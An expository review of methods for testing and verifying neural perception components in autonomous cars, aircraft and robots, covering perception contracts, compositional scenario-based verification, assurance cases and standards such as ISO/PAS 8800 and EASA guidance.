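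In the simplest version, the aircraft is left of the centre line, near it or right of it, and points left, straight ahead or right, so TaxiNet has nine possible estimates. The controller has three commands (turn left, go straight and turn right), and three estimates lead to each.

Suppose the aircraft is on the right and pointing right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right would exceed the angle limit, so it must turn left. The contract also allows the wrong estimates "near the centre, pointing right" and "on the right, pointing straight", because both still produce a left turn.

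The published code includes TaxiNet's measured error rates. Combining them with the contract gives the last two columns of this table, which covers every situation the model can reach.

| True position and heading | Safe commands | Estimate exactly right | Estimate allowed by the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any | 65% | 100% |
| Centre, pointing left | Straight or right | 92% | 99.8% |
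| Centre, pointing right | Straight or left | 50% | 90% |
| Left, straight | Straight or right | 22% | 99% |
| Right, straight | Straight or left | 41% | 88% |
| Left, pointing left | Right | 31% | 97% |
| Right, pointing right | Left | 31% | 74% |

TaxiNet's serious weakness is in the last row, where one estimate in four breaks the contract. Developers relying on an ordinary accuracy test would focus instead on the fourth row, where TaxiNet is right only 22 per cent of the time but almost none of its mistakes matter. The two rows differ far more in safety than in accuracy.

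The calculation remains practical with finer zones, taking 82 seconds with 101 distance zones and so 303 possible estimates. Testers can check each row with single labelled images, so they don't need recorded sequences. TaxiNet clearly does not meet its contract, but Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner is using the contracts to help set requirements for the network.

### Contracts fitted to samples

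A *perception contract* also limits estimation errors according to the true state, but researchers fit it to the behaviour of a particular network. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that assigns a set of acceptable estimates M(*x*) to each true state *x*. It must satisfy two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's estimate is in M(*x*).
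- **Correctness:** the system meets its requirement even if the estimate can be anything in M(*x*).

If both conditions hold and the contract covers every state the system can reach, the system is safe. A larger set makes conformance easier but also allows estimates that might cause a violation.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, started from what the whole system must do to be correct. They studied a simulated car that uses LaneNet, a lane-detecting network, to stay in its lane. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into 40 to 160 regions. In each region, they fitted a linear formula that predicts LaneNet's average estimate from the true values, which captures any consistent bias. They then calculated how far an estimate could stray from that average without making the car's deviation from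 the lane centre grow.

This makes the contract correct by construction, so the tests only have to measure how often the component meets it. With 300 images per region, the true rate is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured rate, at 90 per cent confidence. A measured rate of 95 per cent therefore supports a claim that the true rate is at least 88.8 per cent.

Conformance was worst when the car was in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead, which is also when it was safest. The proof required that the car's deviation never grow, and when the deviation is almost zero, nearly any error makes it grow. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by applying the requirement only when the car is some distance from the centre. A network may therefore fail its contract because the contract is stricter than safety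 requires.

### An automated landing

Li and colleagues start from conformance instead. In their main case study, a simulated aircraft begins its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres above the ground. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes on its way down. The researchers varied the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun, and used the following procedure:

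1. Sample positions and lighting conditions, and run the real perception code on the resulting images.
2. Fit the average estimate for each state, and a radius around it wide enough to include a chosen share of the estimates.
3. Calculate every path the aircraft could take if its estimates can fall anywhere within that radius.
4. If some paths leave the boxes, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, remove the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and repeat.

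They wanted a conformance rate of at least 90 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence and a margin of 1 percentage point. The number of samples needed is

*n* = −ln(0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500,

and they used 40,000. After 12 rounds, the contract included 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates, and all the calculated paths stayed inside the boxes.

They had to remove conditions with dim light, but also some with nearly normal light, where the sun's angle caused glare that hid the runway markings. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions violated it.

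The procedure therefore finds a contract partly by narrowing the operating conditions. This is useful if something prevents the aircraft from attempting an automated landing in the excluded conditions. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from safety to stability, which means that the system returns towards its intended path after a disturbance.

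### When a premise holds 99.9 per cent of the time

The landing proof assumes that every estimate conforms to the contract. The 30 successful landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 410 did not conform. That is an average of nearly 14 per landing, though they may have been concentrated in a few landings. One aircraft left the set of paths calculated in the proof but stayed inside the boxes. For any landing with a nonconforming estimate, the evidence of safety is the simulation, not the proof. By themselves, 30 successes in 30 landings are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent.

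The problem remains even at a much higher conformance rate. Suppose engineers have proved that a car is safe if its detector meets a contract on every image. The detector processes ten images a second and, in tests, meets the contract on 99.9 per cent of them.

| Length of drive | Images | Probability of no breach, if breaches are independent | Lowest possible probability of no breach |
|---|---|---|---|
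| 1 second | 10 | 99.0% | 99% |
| 10 seconds | 100 | 90.5% | 90% |
| 1 minute | 600 | 54.9% | 40% |
| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 36.8% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | About 2 in 10 quadrillion | 0% |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which breaches are spread over as many drives as possible. The probability that a drive of *n* images has no breach is then 1 − 0.001*n*, or zero if *n* is 1,000 or more. At the other extreme, all the breaches could fall in one drive in 1,000, and the proof would apply to the other 999.

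These figures are not the probability that the car stays safe. Most breaches will probably be harmless, but the proof does not cover what happens after the first one.

Engineers can avoid this loss by making the contract about whole drives. If the detector meets its contract throughout at least 99.9 per cent of drives, the car is safe in at least 99.9 per cent of drives, whatever happens in the rest. This claim requires much more testing. By the 3/*n* bound, engineers need about 3,000 drives without a breach.

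Both kinds of claim apply only to the conditions that the testers sampled. Hsieh and colleagues sampled positions and environments uniformly, and they warn against reading their conformance rate as the probability that the system is safe, because real driving will have a different mix of conditions. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception from samples, derives a safety guarantee, and then separately checks that guarantee against data from the setting where the system will operate.

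### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

ScenicProver, a tool by Vin and colleagues, uses contracts about whole simulated runs. The contracts can refer to any quantity in the simulation and how it changes over time.

Engineers can support a contract in three ways. They can prove that it holds in every run. They can simulate many runs and calculate, at a chosen confidence level, a lower bound on the share of runs that meet it. Or they can assume it, for instance because a manufacturer guarantees it. Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies the proofs. ScenicProver then produces an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence.

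If one contract holds in at least a share *p*₁ of runs and another in at least *p*₂, both hold in at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1.

This allows for the worst case, in which the two never fail in the same run, so the failures don't have to be independent. However, the evidence for one contract must be independent of the evidence for the other, because the rule multiplies the contracts' confidence levels.

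The main case study is an emergency brake. The car travels at up to 5.4 metres per second and must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front.

| Contract | Evidence | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| The distance reading is always within 0.1 metres of the truth | Sensor guarantees, a proof and simulation | 95.59% |
| The controller brakes fully whenever the reading is below a danger threshold | Proof | 100% |
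| Full braking slows the car by a fixed amount at each step until it stops | Assumption | 99% |

The car therefore keeps its distance in at least 0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 94.59 per cent of runs. The bounds for perception and braking each have 99.9 per cent confidence, so the confidence in the result is 0.999², or 99.8 per cent.

The reading is the median of radar, laser and camera readings. Only the radar and laser sensors have manufacturers' guarantees, each for certain conditions. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the truth, so the median must be too, whatever the camera reading is. This proof covered 35 per cent of the runs, and the researchers spent all eight hours of simulation on the other 65 per cent. They passed a bound of 91.55 per cent within 15 minutes, whereas simulating everything without the guarantees took eight hours to reach that figure.

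Vin and colleagues describe this as a comparison with testing the whole system, but the published assurance case for the weaker result also combines separate contracts for perception, control and braking, and leaves only perception undivided. Directly testing whether the car kept its distance might have given a higher bound, because a reading can be wrong by more than 0.1 metres without bringing the car too close.

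The result also allows for a violation in about one run in 18, and it applies only to the simulation. The simulated camera added a small random error to the true distance instead of using a neural network. The case study therefore shows that the tool can combine different kinds of evidence correctly, but not that a real learned detector could meet such a contract.

In a second case study, a simulated drone had to follow a wall in wind. Sensor and flight guarantees covered 53 per cent of the situations. After eight hours, the lower bound was 99.81 per cent with the guarantees and 99.61 per cent without them, both at 99.9 per cent confidence. Neither analysis found a failure. The bound was higher with the guarantees because every situation covered by the proof counted as a passed test, which raised the number of passes from 1,752 to 3,718.

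Writing the proofs also takes time. The researchers wrote the emergency brake proofs by hand, which took a long time, while Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks both sets the same way, so a mistake by Claude Code would lead to a rejected proof, not a false guarantee. However, Lean would not detect an unrealistic assumption about a sensor.

### Checking the contract in use

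Engineers can also check a contract after deployment with a *run-time monitor*, which watches the component while the system operates and triggers a fallback, such as stopping, when the component breaks its contract. This is difficult because most of these contracts compare an estimate with the true state, and the system uses a network because it cannot observe that state.

Astorga and colleagues suggest monitoring where extra sensors can measure the true values, such as on a specially equipped road. This reveals more than waiting for the car to leave its lane. A bad estimate that does no harm at low speed on a dry road still counts as a breach, because it could cause a violation at a higher speed or on a wet road.

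Păsăreanu and colleagues instead derived a version of the TaxiNet contract that mentions only the estimates. Such a contract must forbid any estimate that would be dangerous in even one situation consistent with the earlier estimates, so it is usually stricter, and for some systems no usable version exists. It works for the taxiing model because the aircraft starts from a known point and responds predictably to each command, so the monitor can track the true position without observing it. On a real taxiway, wind or a slipping tyre would gradually make the tracked position wrong.

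A model checker confirmed that, in the model, the monitored aircraft never leaves the taxiway or exceeds the angle limit, because the monitor aborts the run at the first forbidden estimate. At the error rates in the published code, it would abort about 8 per cent of runs by the second control step. As runs get longer, the probability of an abort approaches 1, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the operator can tolerate frequent interruptions and aborting is safe, as it is for a taxiing aircraft, which can stop, but not for one in the air.

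Another approach is an *inverse perception contract*, which gives, for each estimate, a set of true states that could have produced it. Suppose a detector reports a vehicle 40 metres away, and in similar cases the true distance has been anywhere from 31 to 42 metres. A cautious controller would act as if the vehicle were 31 metres away. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used such sets to land a real quadcopter safely on a pad, while a controller without them failed.

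Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested the idea on a simulated car following another vehicle along a lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With exact information about its surroundings, the car was safe in all of them. With neural networks for perception, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. When the controller acted on the most dangerous state in each set, the car was also safe in 33 of the other 45 and took only 2.8 per cent longer on average to finish those scenarios.

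In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the true state was sometimes outside the set. The sets came from a second neural network, which Miao and colleagues trained on about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states. On new data, its sets contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The proof of safety requires 100 per cent, so the network does not fully meet the contract on which the proof depends.

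## Can testing be divided by situation instead of by component?

Testers can divide a system's operation into short scenarios, such as a car driving along a straight road and then making a turn. They test the complete system in each scenario, then combine the results into a claim about the whole drive. They don't need to write a contract for the obstacle detector, because every test checks a requirement on the car itself. The claim is valid only if testers started each scenario from the states in which the previous one can end. A state includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the car's position, speed and heading and the positions of other road users.

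### Adding up ten segments

Suppose a route has ten segments and, for each segment, tests support with 99.5 per cent confidence the claim that the car fails at most 0.1 per cent of the time. If all ten claims are true, the probability of a failure somewhere on the route is at most 10 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. The chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 10 × 0.5 = 5 per cent, so the confidence in the 1 per cent limit is at least 95 per cent.

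Both sums rely on the *union bound*, a worst-case rule that holds even if the failures aren't independent. ScenicProver uses the same rule to combine the failure rates of contracts. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the bound as a common way to turn guarantees for single time steps into a guarantee for a whole run.

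For a single ten-segment route, testing each segment separately takes far more driving than testing the whole route. Testers would need about 5,300 runs without a failure for each segment, or 53,000 in total. About 300 drives of the whole route without a failure, or 3,000 segments of driving, would support the same claim. Testing by segment takes less driving when the same segments appear in many routes. Five kinds of segment can form nearly ten million different ten-segment routes, and testers would need only 26,500 short runs to cover them all.

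### When start states and end states don't match

The failure rate measured for a turn must apply to the states in which the car actually enters it. Suppose testers start the turn at many speeds, and the car leaves the road if and only if it enters at more than 15 metres per second. If one test in 1,000 exceeds that speed, the measured failure rate is 0.1 per cent. But if the straight before the turn always brings the car up to 16 metres per second, the car will leave the road every time, even though the tests included that speed.

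Therefore, either the start states must match the end states in both range and proportions, or the limit must hold for each start state separately. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) take the second approach in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*. Each learned subsystem must complete its task with at least a stated probability from every entry state, and every state it can finish in must be an entry state of the next subsystem.

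Experiments with a simulated robot arm show how large the effect of a mismatch can be. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, tested a model that controls the arm using camera images and written instructions. Its individual skills, such as opening a drawer or pushing a plate, succeeded 98.0 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers ran one skill straight after another, in 64 different pairs, the rate fell to 14.2 per cent. Returning the arm to its usual starting position between skills raised it to 82.8 per cent. Many of the remaining failures were collisions with things the first skill had moved. With the middle drawer open, the arm hit the drawer in all ten attempts to push the plate, but it still turned on the stove every time.

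*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied the ten worst three-skill chains in a similar set of tasks. The skills succeeded 79 per cent of the time on their own, so multiplying their success rates predicts that the chains would succeed about half the time (0.79³ = 0.49). They succeeded 7.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers used the simulator to put drawers and objects back in their usual starting positions, success rose to 51.8 per cent, close to the prediction.

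More tests from the same start states would not have revealed the problem, only narrowed the confidence interval around a success rate that doesn't apply to the chain. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) similarly suggests that more training examples from prepared start states would add little because the skills already work there.

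A better remedy is to save the states in which one scenario ends and start the next scenario from them. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) describes a way to train robot skills like this. Testers can do the same, although changing an early scenario may then require retesting all the later ones.

### A proof for any track

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, used this kind of division to prove that a simulated model racing car can safely complete any track made from five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. The car measures its distance from the walls with 21 laser beams. Separate neural networks steer it through the two kinds of turn, and others identify the kind of segment it is in.

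Each kind of segment has a *pre-region*, a set of states in which the car may enter, and a *post-region*, a set in which it may leave. The proof has two parts:

1. From every state in the pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without hitting a wall.
2. Every state in a post-region is also in the pre-region of whatever segment comes next.

The first part covers all the networks working together, so the car is safe even if it briefly mistakes a turn for a straight.

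A program found suitable regions by trial and error. It simulated the car from random states in a small pre-region, and whenever a run ended outside the current post-region, it enlarged the post-region to include the end state. It then enlarged the next pre-region to match. If a region had to include a state from which the car had crashed, the search failed. The researchers repeated the whole process three or four times, adjusting the training each time, before they had a controller they could verify.

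On a track 1.5 metres wide, the pre-region the program found was 8 centimetres wide and 24 centimetres long. It allowed only one speed and a range of headings about a third of a degree wide. The guarantee therefore does not cover a car that a bump has pushed 10 centimetres sideways.

The proof also took about 36,500 hours of computation for the four turns. The researchers divided the pre-region for each turn into 1,000 pieces, and an average piece took between 6 and 12 hours. But they had to do this only once to cover all possible tracks. For comparison, they trained single networks to drive one complete track, and none of them finished a lap safely.

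### Replacing the proof with simulation

Proofs of this kind work only for fairly small networks. *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023) treats the system as a black box and simulates it instead. In the first case study, one car follows another along a road to an intersection, where the leading car turns left, turns right or goes straight. The cars must stay 5 to 15 metres apart.

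The method simulates the approach to the intersection many times and saves the positions and headings of both cars at the end of each run. It stops when the average of these end states settles. Each of the three continuations then starts from states sampled from those saved.

The cars always met the requirement on the approach, and they met it in 91, 90 and 88 per cent of runs in the three continuations. Since each continuation is equally likely, the estimate for the whole drive is

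1.00 × (0.91 + 0.90 + 0.88) / 3 = 0.90.

Simulating whole drives gave 0.88 but needed 3.85 times as many simulator steps and took six hours instead of two. The method needed fewer steps because it simulated the uneventful approach 76 times instead of 639. In a search for violations, it needed about half as many steps as a search through whole drives.

These figures are estimates without a guaranteed margin of error. The average end state can settle before the simulator has produced a rare but dangerous end state, such as the following car arriving at an angle. The later scenarios would then never start from that state.

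The method also works only for *memoryless* requirements, which a tester can check at each moment without knowing what happened earlier. The limits on distance are memoryless. The requirement "The car must not nearly stop more than once" isn't, because a car that nearly stops once on the approach and once in the turn meets it in each scenario but violates it over the whole drive. A later summary, *Towards Fully-Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yalcinkaya, Fremont and Seshia, 2024), justifies the restriction on the grounds that most requirements on such systems are memoryless, including avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights.

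### Changing light on a taxiway

Scenarios can also differ in conditions instead of their place on a route. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) analysed TaxiNet, the taxiing aircraft's perception network, separately in bright and dark conditions. It classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones.

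Their algorithm has three steps:

1. For each condition, build a Markov chain from a separate confusion matrix, as in the earlier analysis of TaxiNet.
2. Summarise a scenario of fixed length by calculating, for each start state, the probability of failure and the probability of ending in each of the other states.
3. Combine the summaries of successive scenarios by multiplying and adding these probabilities.

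A small example from the paper has two safe states. From state 1, a scenario fails with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with probability 0.6 and ends in state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2, it fails with probability 0.1. If the system starts in state 1 and goes through the scenario twice, it fails with probability

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

Because the summary keeps track of where each scenario ends, the start states of the next one match automatically.

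Each TaxiNet scenario lasted 20 time steps. The aircraft had at least a 90 per cent probability of starting on the centre line, pointing straight ahead.

| Lighting | Highest probability of failure over two scenarios |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One confusion matrix for all images | 30.7% |

An analysis based on the single matrix would suggest that the system is dangerous everywhere, when most of the danger comes from poor light.

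In a second case study, a simulated racing car had a failure probability of up to 33.8 per cent over four left turns in a row. Over a right turn, two straights and one left turn, the figure was 51.4 per cent. The right turn and the straights account for at most 6 percentage points of this, so the car was more likely to fail on one left turn after them than on four left turns from a good starting position. A failure rate for left turns alone would not have shown this.

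Calculating the TaxiNet summaries took 80 seconds, and combining them then took almost no time. A standard model checker took 7 seconds to analyse two bright scenarios as one run, but 482 seconds to analyse 64. Dividing the analysis by scenario therefore saves time when sequences are long or numerous.

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for sequences whose order nobody knows in advance. Engineers look for a set of starting conditions from which every scenario fails with probability at most ε, and after which a system that has not failed is still in that set. Any *k* scenarios in any order then fail with probability at most

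1 − (1 − ε)^*k*.

For a mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the researchers found such a set with ε = 0.306, so the bound reaches 84 per cent after five scenarios. The rule is more useful for a safer system. For the racing car on straights, ε was 0, so the bound stays at 0 for a straight of any length.

Someone still has to decide which conditions to separate, and within each condition the calculation still treats successive misreadings as independent.

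### Requirements that depend on history

In October 2026, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, extended the simulation method to requirements that are not memoryless. *Statistical model checking* means estimating from many simulated runs how often a system meets a requirement. Their algorithm works as follows:

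1. Turn the requirement into a *monitor*, a small state machine that records the relevant history. For "must not nearly stop more than once", its states are "no near-stops", "one near-stop" and "violated".
2. Simulate each basic scenario separately and store the runs.
3. For each stored run and each state the monitor could be in at the start, work out its state at the end.
4. Weight each run by how likely its start state is after the previous scenario, divided by how likely it was in the tests.
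5. Carry the probabilities of the monitor's states from one scenario to the next.

The weighting in step 4 is called *importance sampling*. Suppose half the test runs of an intersection start at 5 metres per second and half at 10, and the failure rates are 2 and 10 per cent. The plain average is 6 per cent. If cars arriving from a straight road travel at 10 metres per second 90 per cent of the time, the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the corrected rate is

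0.5 × 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 10 = 9.2 per cent.

If cars arrive at 15 metres per second, no weighting can help, because no test started at that speed.

Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving controller on straights, curves, intersections and roundabouts. They combined these basic scenarios into seven longer ones and checked four requirements on each. Estimates from 1,000 runs per basic scenario differed from estimates from 1,000 whole drives by 3.9 percentage points on average. The largest difference was 11.6 points, which they attribute to a poor match between the end states of one scenario and the start states of the next.

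They describe the agreement as close, but for the two safety requirements on routes with a fixed order, the combined estimate was more favourable than the direct one in nine of ten cases, by up to 7.8 points. A tester who relied on it would usually have thought the car safer than it was. Unlike ScenicProver, the method also gives no lower bound with a stated confidence.

With 15 minutes for each basic scenario, the method produced an average of 14.6 times as many runs as 15 minutes of simulating whole drives, and its estimates settled faster. For one requirement on a route with segments in random order, the estimate from the 20 whole drives that fit in the time was 27.5 points away from the one based on 1,000 drives. The combined estimate was within 1.4 points of its own 1,000-run value. But when the researchers gave both approaches the same total simulation time, they did about equally well.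 As in the ten-segment example, the saving comes from reusing the runs on many routes.

The calculation assumes that the controller has no memory, but many driving systems have one. The software in the Tempe crash, for example, predicted an object's path from its earlier positions. For such a system, testers would have to save the software's internal state at the end of each scenario, along with the car's position and speed. The start states would then be much harder to match, because the method uses samples to estimate how likely each state is, and this works poorly when a state consists of many numbers.

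### Finding the cause of a failure

Dividing by situation can show when a system fails. In a second case study by Yalcinkaya and colleagues, the cars met the distance requirement in 94 per cent of runs with oil barrels on the road but in only 63 per cent with a wall blocking half of it. This result does not identify the faulty component. The following car's camera software may have misjudged the distance, or its controller may have steered badly around the wall. To find out, engineers still have to test the parts separately or replace one of them with a perfect version.

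The cause of a failure may lie in an earlier scenario than the one in which the failure occurs. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), which examines robots doing household tasks of about fifteen steps, warns that "failures surface downstream of their causes". If a car leaves a straight too fast and crashes in the turn, the fault may lie in how it drove the straight, even though it met the requirement there.

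Retraining a component also requires more retesting when tests are divided by situation than when they are divided by component. Every stored run used the complete system, so with a new obstacle detector, any of the results might no longer hold, even for scenarios in which the old detector never made a mistake.

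## How do developers and regulators divide testing between levels?

Developers of safety-critical systems usually test at every level, and most organise the work around the *V process*. Engineers work down the left side of the V, splitting the requirements for the whole system into requirements for its parts. They work up the right side, testing each part, then connected parts, then the complete system. Each test checks the requirement at the same level on the left side.

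Take the emergency brake with the extra radar, approaching a stationary vehicle at 22 metres per second.

| Level | Requirement, set on the way down | Test, run on the way up |
|---|---|---|
| Whole car | Stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle | Drive at an obstacle in a simulator and on a track |
| Braking system | Start full braking more than 35.25 metres away | Connect the parts and record where braking starts |
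| Obstacle detector | Find the obstacle by the third image | Run the detector on stored image sequences |

A pass in the bottom row supports the row above only if the engineers split the requirement correctly. If they assumed better brakes than the car has, the detector can pass its test and the car can still stop too close. So at the top of the V, engineers check both that the system meets its written requirements (*verification*) and that a system meeting those requirements is safe in real use (*validation*).

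The lowest level of the V is hard to apply to a learned component. A reviewer can compare conventional code with its requirement line by line, but nobody can do this with a network's parameters. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), which certifies aircraft, acknowledges that engineers may find it difficult to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system.

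### Road vehicles

For cars, two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover most of how testing is divided between levels. ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when glare blinds a camera that is working as designed. Developers following it verify sensing, planning and actuation separately, then verify the integrated system, and finally estimate the risk from situations nobody has listed.

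The second document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is better known as ISO/PAS 8800. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard, and it is still in its first edition. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates its main duties and works through an example. Developers must

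- test the AI components that can run alone, with pass and fail criteria for each test case
- join the components step by step and verify the integrated AI system
- confirm that the AI system still meets its safety requirements inside the vehicle.

If a detector meets its requirements for only some inputs, developers must also tell the people responsible for the vehicle which ones. Each developer sets the thresholds from its own safety analysis, so two manufacturers can follow the same specification but hold their detectors to different standards.

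### Aircraft

The most detailed aviation guidance on how to divide testing is the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. It adds a second V below the V-shaped development process, forming a W. The W came out of an earlier joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops machine vision for aircraft (EASA and Daedalean, *CoDANN II*, 2021). The second V covers collecting data, training the model, testing it, and moving it to the computer that will run it in the aircraft.

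Under the EASA guidance, the tests build up as follows.

| What developers test | What they should show |
|---|---|
| The trained model | Performance on test data, stability under small disturbances, and robustness in bad weather and on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs |
| The model on its final hardware | The conversion has not harmed the model's properties |
| The learned component on its final hardware, then connected to its sensors and neighbouring parts | It meets every requirement that engineers assigned to it |
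| The component in the complete system | The same requirements, by traditional methods |

Developers should report the model's measured performance back to the engineers who assess the system's safety. They should also test every combination of values for each pair of operating parameters, such as each kind of weather with each level of brightness. Ul Haq and colleagues used this coverage rule for their driving scenarios.

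The last row is the weak point. EASA considers that existing aviation methods cover the fully integrated system, but those methods rely on passing requirements down to components, and the agency now says those requirements may not fully describe a learned component. If they omit something important, testing the component against them will not reveal the omission.

Developers also get little help defining the operating conditions that all these tests should cover. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method for this because EASA's guidance does not provide one. The component's operating conditions can differ from the system's. For example, a developer may restrict the component to better weather than the aircraft will fly in. The rest of the system must then handle the worse weather.

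None of this is binding yet. The concept paper is meant to prepare applicants for later rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. The agency made its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025, and says the proposal responds to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act.

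### Automated driving as a whole

The new United Nations regulation on automated driving starts at the level of the whole system, the top of the V-model. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system, and monitor their vehicles after deployment. Their test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria.

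The regulation contains few fixed tests. Japan's representative explained at a March 2026 meeting that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, management and monitoring than on strict pass and fail criteria, as reported on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. A parallel set of global rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for virtual, track and road tests. Manufacturers therefore decide how much component testing to do and have to defend that choice.

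The regulation has been "adopted" only in the sense that the UN's vehicle forum voted for it on 24 June, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. Under a notice dated 30 July, the participating countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot apply before late January 2027.

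### How an assurance case joins the levels

A safety case is an *assurance case* about safety. Engineers start with a claim about the whole system and split it into narrower claims until they can support each one with a test result, a proof or a record of how people did the work. Component test results support claims near the bottom of this hierarchy, so engineers also have to explain why those results support the claim about the whole system.

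The best-known method for the part of the case that concerns a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. It has six stages:

1. Describe the system and assign some of its safety requirements to the learned component.
2. Turn those into requirements on the model's performance and robustness.
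3. Collect data that reflects the requirements.
4. Train models and select one.
5. Verify the selected model on data that its developers did not use.
6. Put the model into the system and test it there.

The first two stages turn system requirements into component requirements. Hawkins's example for ISO/PAS 8800, a network that detects stop signs, follows almost the same order and shows how much depends on those two stages.

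| Stage of the argument | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a set number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Learned component | Detects a stop sign correctly in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, rarely reports one that isn't there, and places it within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage |

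To move from the first row to the second, engineers estimate how many stop signs a car meets in 1,000 miles, how many detections the decision software needs before it acts on a sign, and how far away the car must start braking. They can check each estimate against data, but they also need to know how the detector's misses are distributed. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and records ten images a second takes 40 images over 80 metres. A detector that finds the sign in 95 per cent of images might miss two of the 40 images of every sign, or all 40 images of one sign in 20. The decision software can handle the first pattern, but in the second the car may drive through the junction without stopping.

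The limit on false signs also leaves many errors for other components to catch. Its wording is ambiguous, but it appears to allow false signs in up to 1 per cent of frames. At ten frames a second, that allows 360 false detections an hour, and the decision software has to reject nearly all of them.

The step from the second row to the third rests on judgement. Mean average precision combines misses, false reports and position errors in one number, so a model can reach 0.90 with few misses and many false reports, or the reverse. Hawkins describes the threshold as an acceptable trade-off between them and says developers must justify it. Hawkins suggests checking that a position error large enough to break the precision requirement also breaks the 1.2-metre limit, which would show that the model requirement is not too strict. But the safety argument needs the converse, that any model which reaches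 0.90 stays within 1.2 metres. A developer could avoid much of the difficulty by scoring the three component requirements directly on the labelled frames.

The example also shows how component test results can change requirements higher up the V. The chosen model kept its precision above 0.90 only up to the middle of the simulated haze scale. Hawkins notes that such a result may force the engineers to renegotiate the vehicle's requirements, for example by letting it operate only up to a certain level of fog. The example ends with component verification, before the tests that would show whether 0.90 was the right threshold.

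Assurance cases make such gaps visible but don't supply a rule for closing them. Zheng, Ruchkin and 12 other specialists in testing and verification list the step from component evidence to system claims as one of four open challenges in their October 2026 research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Robustness scores, failure rates, proofs about simplified models and records from run-time monitors are useful, they write, but none automatically implies that the complete system is safe. They warn against merging these into a single confidence score, because a proof and a simulation fail for different reasons.

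One proposal is for components to pass on more information with their outputs. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", a perception component would report how certain the label is, the evidence for it, and the conditions under which it is reliable. Testers could then check how the components that receive this output handle uncertainty. Without this information, a planner can plan correctly for the scene it receives even though the perception component has missed a pedestrian.

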